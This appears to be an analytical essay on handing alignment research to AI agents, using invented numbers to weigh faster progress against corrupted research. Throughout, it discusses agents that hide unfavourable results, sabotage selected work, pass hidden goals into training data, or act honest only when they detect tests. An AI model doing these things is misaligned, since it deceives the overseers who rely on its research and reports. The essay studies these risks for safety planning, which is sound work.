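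Another remedy is to rely on fewer studies, which leaves fewer connections to understand. An agent could pick out the most important papers, but the company would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest "compactification", in which an agent periodically produces a few new studies that aim to capture the findings of a large body of research. Developers would score these studies on how well a different agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. People could then check the small set thoroughly.

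Condensing the research into a few studies would make review easier, but a good score shows only that the new studies reflect the old ones. If the original research depends on a false assumption, an accurate condensed version probably will too. However, a reviewer is more likely to notice the assumption when reading five studies than when reading 5,000.

Debate and similar methods cannot yet do the combining either. Bowkis and colleagues note that these methods break a hard question into easier ones but assume that the answers are simple to put back together. This assumption holds for the steps of a proof, but not for a set of related probabilities. They propose testing how well agents predict groups of related events, which would at least measure the skill on questions with known answers.

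### When nobody knows the probabilities

No company knows s or d, so a precise likelihood ratio based on guesses at them would be misleading. Tests have found little spontaneous sabotage but could miss an agent that sabotages only selected work, and detection rates vary widely with the type of flaw.

But a company can often decide what to improve without knowing either number precisely. Return to the single study, and suppose the company can afford one of two improvements. It could build a better test, which honestly misses 5% of unsafe models instead of 10%, or it could improve its checks so that they catch 90% of hidden results instead of 50%. The likelihood ratio for a favourable result would be:

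| Share of bad results the agent hides | No improvement | Better test | Better checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8 | 12.9 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The two improvements are equally good when the agent hides about 13% of bad results, so the company only has to judge whether the agent is likely to hide more or less than that. If the company can't rule out an agent that hides every bad result, better checks are the safer choice, because a better test is almost useless against such an agent.

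The same approach works for the ten studies with a 5% chance of a shared flaw. Halving the chance that each study clears an unsafe model, from 0.3 to 0.15, leaves the combined ratio at 7.6. Cutting the chance of the shared flaw to 1% raises it to about 35. The exact figures depend on the invented inputs, but reducing the chance of a shared flaw raises the ratio more as long as that flaw is much more likely than ten separate mistakes.

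When one agent runs several studies, s may reflect a flaw that they all share. A value of s = 0.2 could mean that the agent hides one bad result in five, or that there is a one in five chance that it hides them all. For a single study, the two are equivalent. Over ten studies, an agent that hides bad results only occasionally will probably report some of them, while one that always hides them will produce ten favourable reports unless the checks catch it.

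## Weighing corrupted research against falling behind

A company would be safer without research agents if the errors its reviewers missed did more harm than the agents' extra research prevented. This could be true even if the agents did useful safety research and the reviewers caught most of the errors.

Suppose a company allows its safety researchers only AI that answers questions, and their slower progress leaves a 10% risk of disaster. With agents they would get more done, and the risk would fall to 6%. But there is a 20% chance that an important part of the agents' research is corrupt, meaning wrong or misleading, whether by accident or by design. If nobody notices, there is a 30% chance that the corruption proves decisive, for instance because the company releases a deceptive model that it believes to be honest. If checks catch corruption with probability d, the agents add a risk of

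0.2 × 0.3 × (1 − d) = 0.06 × (1 − d)

(All these numbers are invented, as are the variations on them that follow.) Faster research removes four percentage points of risk, so the agents are worth using if they add less than four. Checks therefore have to catch more than a third of the corruption. In general, the condition is

d > 1 − b / (c × k)

where b is the drop in risk from faster research, c is the chance of corruption, and k is the chance that undetected corruption proves decisive. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

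| Change to the example | Share of corruption that checks must catch |
|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| Agents cut the risk to 8% instead of 6% | 67% |
| Agents cut the risk to 4% | None |
| The chance of corruption is 40% | 67% |
| The chance of corruption is 10% | None |
| Undetected corruption is decisive 90% of the time | 78% |

Nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of two, so the calculation can't settle whether to use agents. It is more useful for working out what someone must believe to favour using them.

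The detection rate d should be the rate for corruption that would change the release decision. Reviewers might catch 80% of wrong equations but only 10% of missing experiments. If a missing experiment would lead the company to release the deceptive model, d is close to 10%, and with the other original numbers unchanged, the company shouldn't use the agents.

The benefit of speed is also less smooth than a drop from 10% to 6% suggests. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that researchers need to solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI reaches that level. Suppose a dangerous model is two years away. At the speeds in the earlier invented example, a team with an oracle does the equivalent of 3.2 years of unaided research in that time, and a team with agents and human review does 5.8. Both teams finish if the problem needs three years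 of work, but neither does if it needs seven, in which case the agents have added a risk of corruption without any benefit. The agents change the outcome only if the problem needs between 3.2 and 5.8 years of work.

On the other hand, the example is unfair to agents because it assumes that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, never corrupts the research. Suppose the chance of corrupted research is 10% with an oracle and 20% with agents, with the same checks on both. Switching to agents then adds 0.03 × (1 − d) to the risk. Even with no checks, that is three points, less than the four that agents save. Agents do have more opportunities to go wrong, since they take many steps that nobody watches and can alter data as well as misreport it. But anyone who would trust an oracle to design the same experiments needs to explain why an agent's version would be so much worse.

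Better checks also take time, which reduces the benefit of using agents. The total risk might look like this:

| Review of agents' work | Risk before counting corruption | Corruption caught | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| Light | 6.5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Thorough | 8% | 80% | 9.2% |
| Exhaustive | 10% | 95% | 10.3% |

With these numbers, thorough review is best, but it beats the restriction by less than one point. Exhaustive review does worse than the restriction because it uses up all the time the agents saved.

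### Failures that people can and can't see

The calculation assumes that a disaster from slow research and a disaster from corrupt research are equally hard to avoid. Bowkis and colleagues explain that they may not be, because agents and people will know if together they fail to find a way to align the next model, but will think they have succeeded if their research contains a serious error that nobody notices.

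A company that knows it has no solution can delay releasing the model. If this prevented half the disasters that slow research would otherwise cause, the risk would be 5% under the restriction and 3% with agents. Agents would then reduce the risk by two percentage points instead of four, and checks would have to catch two thirds of the corruption. A company that would release the model anyway gains little from knowing that it is behind.

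Falling behind can be hard to see too. A slow team may not know which kinds of deception it has never tested for. Human researchers also write convincing papers that turn out to be wrong. Transformer gives the example of a 2006 paper that helped to establish one protein as the cause of Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, but the hypothesis it supported drew thousands of citations and guided the field for nearly 20 years. Transformer warns that AI research could go wrong in the same way within months, because each generation of models would help to build the next and pass on its blind spots.

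False confidence could also make corruption more likely to be decisive. If agents' work has held up for a year, a company may start releasing models based on that work alone and drop some of its other precautions. If that raised k from 30% to 50%, checks would have to catch 60% of the corruption instead of 33%, while reviewers were becoming less suspicious. Rob Wiblin told Bengio in their interview that he thought companies would most likely fully automate AI research and feel reassured because the AI monitoring that research had flagged nothing.

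*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short essay on the risk of complacency, proposes secretly giving safety researchers faulty AI output to see whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to catch harder ones. The essay's author now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, but a company could run a simpler version by regularly planting errors in the work its reviewers see. The company could then estimate d, at least for the kinds of error it planted.

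Agents built for safety research might also speed up capabilities research. If this raised the risk with agents from 6% to 7%, checks would have to catch half the corruption. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith replies that safety teams can make heavy use of existing agents without building better ones. He also thinks that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers can add little. This is convincing for a small outside group but weaker for a safety team inside a leading company, whose colleagues in capabilities research could use its tools the next day, though they probably have good agents of their own.

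### Slowing capabilities research instead

The comparison so far is based on a fixed pace of capabilities research, and a slowdown would change it. Suppose the dangerous model in the example were four years away instead of two. The team with an oracle could then do 6.4 years' worth of research, more than the 5.8 that the team with agents could do in two years. A company that could count on such a slowdown could rely on it instead of using agents, with no extra risk of corrupted research.

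A slowdown also lets agents do more work in total, since they could do 11.6 years' worth in four years. But a long enough slowdown leaves them little risk to remove. If the risk fell to 3% under the restriction and 2% with agents, checks would have to catch 83% of the corruption. Carlsmith accepts this logic and thinks that, if extreme restraint were possible, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the workers people trust most, who would plausibly be human for a while.

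Carlsmith doesn't expect that much restraint to be available. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he distinguishes slowdowns that one developer can carry out alone from those that need several. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead by spending the time on safety, but the time it gains is limited to the size of that lead. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone else. That research may help somewhat, but the developers still in the race pose the same kinds of risk. A slowdown longer than the lead requires an agreement or a law.

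People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Bengio used the comparison in his interview with Wiblin to explain why companies and countries cut corners on safety. Carlsmith thinks the comparison may be too pessimistic. In his illustration, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing gives you a 50% chance of a surviving world led by your country, while holding back gives you a 90% chance of a surviving world that nobody dominates. Counting extinction as worth 0, holding back is better as long as you value a world nobody dominates more than about 56% as much as one your country leads.

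Under those assumptions, neither country wants to change course once both are holding back or both are rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, and assuming that the other side will cheat is harmful. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless, which no argument about incentives will fix.

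He is more optimistic about regulation within one country than about international restraint. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He worries that an international agreement to restrain AI could concentrate power over it in very few hands or give up ground to authoritarian governments. The agreement would also have to leave room for alignment research, which is difficult because some of that research needs the powerful models the agreement is meant to hold back.

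Carlsmith therefore wants to be able to slow down but also to keep automating safety research. Agents could help with a slowdown. He expects automated experiments to produce evidence of danger, and a government is more likely to act on a demonstration that a model deceives people than on a warning that it might.

### Whether companies would put agents to work on safety

Some people doubt the proposal because companies might assign few agents to alignment research, however good the agents are. Companies already assign most of their capable human researchers to capabilities, and they may well assign human-level agents in the same proportions. The leading company will say that it can't move agents to alignment because its nearest rival is a few months behind, and it will still have that excuse when the models are much more dangerous.

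There is some evidence for this. Transformer reports that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and that by 2025 the number had grown sixfold but safety was still a small fraction of AI research. OpenAI's superalignment team, which was promised 20% of the company's computing power, did not last. Bengio told Wiblin that the leading companies are so absorbed in keeping up with one another that they focus entirely on small changes to their current methods.

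A small share could still be enough. If a company always devotes 5% of its research effort to safety and AI multiplies all its research by ten, safety researchers get ten times as much done. They don't gain on capabilities research, but they might not need to if the agents get better at alignment at least as fast as it gets harder. Nobody knows whether the agents will improve that fast. A company could also raise the share as its models become more dangerous, though that would be easier to believe if it had already started.

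Using fewer agents doesn't necessarily worsen the trade-off, because half as much agent research might bring half the benefit and half the risk of corruption, leaving the break-even point unchanged. The trade-off does worsen if a company does little safety research with its agents but relies heavily on the results when deciding whether to release a model, because the benefit shrinks while the danger from one corrupt study stays the same.

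Carlsmith acknowledges the related concern that talk of using AI for safety will give companies an excuse to press ahead with dangerous development. He thinks people should judge the idea on its merits and deal with its misuse separately. That is reasonable for a researcher deciding what to work on, but a regulator has less reason to separate the two, because regulators have to judge what companies will do with the idea. Companies could make that judgment easier by publishing how much of their agents' computing time goes to safety research and what kind of result would delay a release.

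### Which research to hand over first

The balance between speed and corruption differs from one kind of research to another. *Can we safely automate alignment research* divides research by how people judge the results:

- In "number-go-up" research, people mainly ask whether a score improved. Training a model to do better on an honesty benchmark is an example.
- In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. A study of whether models lie more often after failing a long task would belong here. So would mathematics, because people have reliable ways to check a proof.
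- In conceptual research, they can do little except think about it. Deciding how much a weak model's honesty reveals about a much stronger one is an example, at least while nobody can safely test the stronger one.

Carlsmith would automate the first two kinds before the third, because people have a much weaker record of judging work in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism. A commenter on the essay objected that normal science relies heavily on conceptual progress. It does, but the division depends on how people can check an idea, not on how they came up with it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research because it made testable predictions.

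Cotton-Barratt's division into empirical, conceptual and direct work complicates this order because he counts benchmark design, often the hardest part of an empirical project today, as conceptual research. A company could hand "empirical research" over to agents and find that its staff still have to design the benchmarks, which many more agents now depend on. Cotton-Barratt doesn't think it is urgent to automate empirical work faster, since companies will develop nearly the same skills for capabilities research anyway. He thinks it matters more to prepare better descriptions of what the agents should measure.

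His category of direct work has no equivalent in Carlsmith's division, and its tasks carry very different risks. One task is to search training data for examples that might teach a model to lie. If an agent misses some, the company is no worse off than if nobody had looked, provided it doesn't drop other checks. Another task is to write the training data. An agent that does this badly affects the new model directly, and an agent with a hidden goal could try to pass that goal on to the model. Companies should be much slower to hand over the second task, even though a single score might seem to measure how well it went.

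Cotton-Barratt imagines an extreme form of direct work, in which an AI that already cares somewhat about being aligned examines each change to itself as it learns. This would apply all of the AI's intelligence to the problem, but it would be hard to know beforehand whether the AI cared enough for the changes to go in the right direction.

Within empirical research, the search for failures looks like the best place to start, because when an agent reports that it made a model lie, staff can check by replaying the conversation. A report that it found no lies is harder to verify, since staff have to check everything the agent did and consider what it didn't try. A company could therefore accept reports of failures from agents that it wouldn't trust to report that there were none. Reducing failures that several benchmarks already measure is nearly as suitable, as long as people keep some of the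 tests hidden from the agents.

After that, the most valuable experiments may be those that test ways of checking research. Carlsmith suggests training a model without recent results in string theory, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use it to reproduce those results. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people spot them. For forecasting, they could ask AI to predict what will happen in a simulated society, then run the simulation to check the predictions. If a review method worked in all these settings, people would have better grounds for using it on conceptual alignment research.

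Bowkis and colleagues want similar experiments, including tasks that an expert can mark but a non-expert can't. They are less hopeful about what success would prove. For example, a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might learn what makes models honest, or only how models behave on those tests. If the tests are poor measures of honesty, better predictions won't help. Someone would have to judge the model's work on the real problem to find out which it had learned, and people lacked that ability in the first place. The experiments could still expose review methods that fail even on easier problems, before a company relies on them.

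### Dividing work between agents, oracles and people

A company can set different rules for different parts of its research. For example, to test a new model for deception, its staff could decide what counts as a lie and which situations matter most, then ask an AI that only answers questions to criticise their plan. Agents could then write and run the test conversations, and other staff could audit the results and decide whether to release the model.

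Suppose experiments take up most of the time, so this arrangement saves three of the four percentage points that agents would save by doing everything. Suppose it also has only a third of the corruption risk, or 2%, because agents no longer make the most important judgements. If checks catch half of that, the total risk is 7% + 2% × 0.5 = 8%, compared with 10% under the restriction. If judgement takes up most of the time instead, and the arrangement saves only one point, the total is 10%, the same as under the restriction.

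Another reason Wen and colleagues give for dividing the work this way is that handing well-specified problems to agents leaves researchers more time for vaguer and riskier ideas that need human judgement. How much time researchers gain depends on how long they spend reviewing the agents' work.

The division is imperfect. An agent that only "runs the conversations" still chooses the wording and decides which ambiguous replies count as lies. If the oracle is the same model as the agents, it will probably overlook the same gaps in the plan. The staff who make the final decision may also get into the habit of approving whatever reaches them. Agents could reduce the first problem by listing every judgement they made, so that reviewers can reverse one and see whether the conclusion changes.

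Carlsmith distinguishes building an automated researcher as good as the best people from "hand-off", when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of its work. A company could build such a researcher without reaching hand-off, perhaps indefinitely. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests that regulators or companies might draw a line shortly before hand-off. That seems sensible, because people who can still follow the research can at least say what they would need to see before they stopped following it.

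### Where the main positions disagree

The disagreements about the proposal fall on different premises:

| Who | Main argument | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic | Agents already do well on research that a test can score | None, for that kind of research |
| Carlsmith | People are too slow and too few, and experiments give them something to check | The third, for conceptual research |
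| Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute | Serious errors can survive review, and a wrong safety assessment may allow no second attempt | The third, and therefore the fourth |
| Bengio | An AI that seems honest may be pretending | The fourth, and partly the first |
| People who doubt companies' incentives | Most agents will work on capabilities | The fourth |

The views of the researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are closer than they might seem. Wen and colleagues call automation "already practical" only where a test can grade the outcome. They expect that agents rewarded for outcomes alone will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify, so they suggest training agents to make their ideas understandable. Bowkis and colleagues don't want to abandon automation, but they want researchers to learn how to train agents on hard-to-supervise tasks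 before anyone depends on the results.

They disagree about whether success on measurable problems will lead to success on problems that can't be measured. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents for research that no test can grade. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody could confirm that the solution had worked there. Anthropic's mixed results on new tasks favour the more cautious view for now, though they come from one early experiment with small models.

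Bengio wants the bar to be "really, really high" before an AI may design its successor. He disputes the first premise in part because he thinks a system without goals could do much of the scientific work. His strongest argument concerns the fourth premise. Today's models can often detect tests, so a good record is weak evidence of good motives. But his view that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable doesn't by itself favour the restriction, because in the example the restriction leaves a 10% risk and using agents might leave less. He wants a third option with a lower risk than either, and he accepts that this takes politics as well as research. He told Wiblin that he would like a group of countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others.

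Carlsmith would welcome such an agreement but doesn't think anyone should count on it. If it fails, he would rather have spent the time learning to use agents safely, while Bengio would rather have spent it on a different kind of AI. Both approaches could fail, but the world can pursue both because they need different people and money.

People who doubt companies' incentives can accept that agents do good research and that reviewers catch the errors, and still not believe the promised fall from 10% to 6% will happen. So better checks won't persuade them. They would need to see companies commit computing power to safety and keep it there when a rival catches up.
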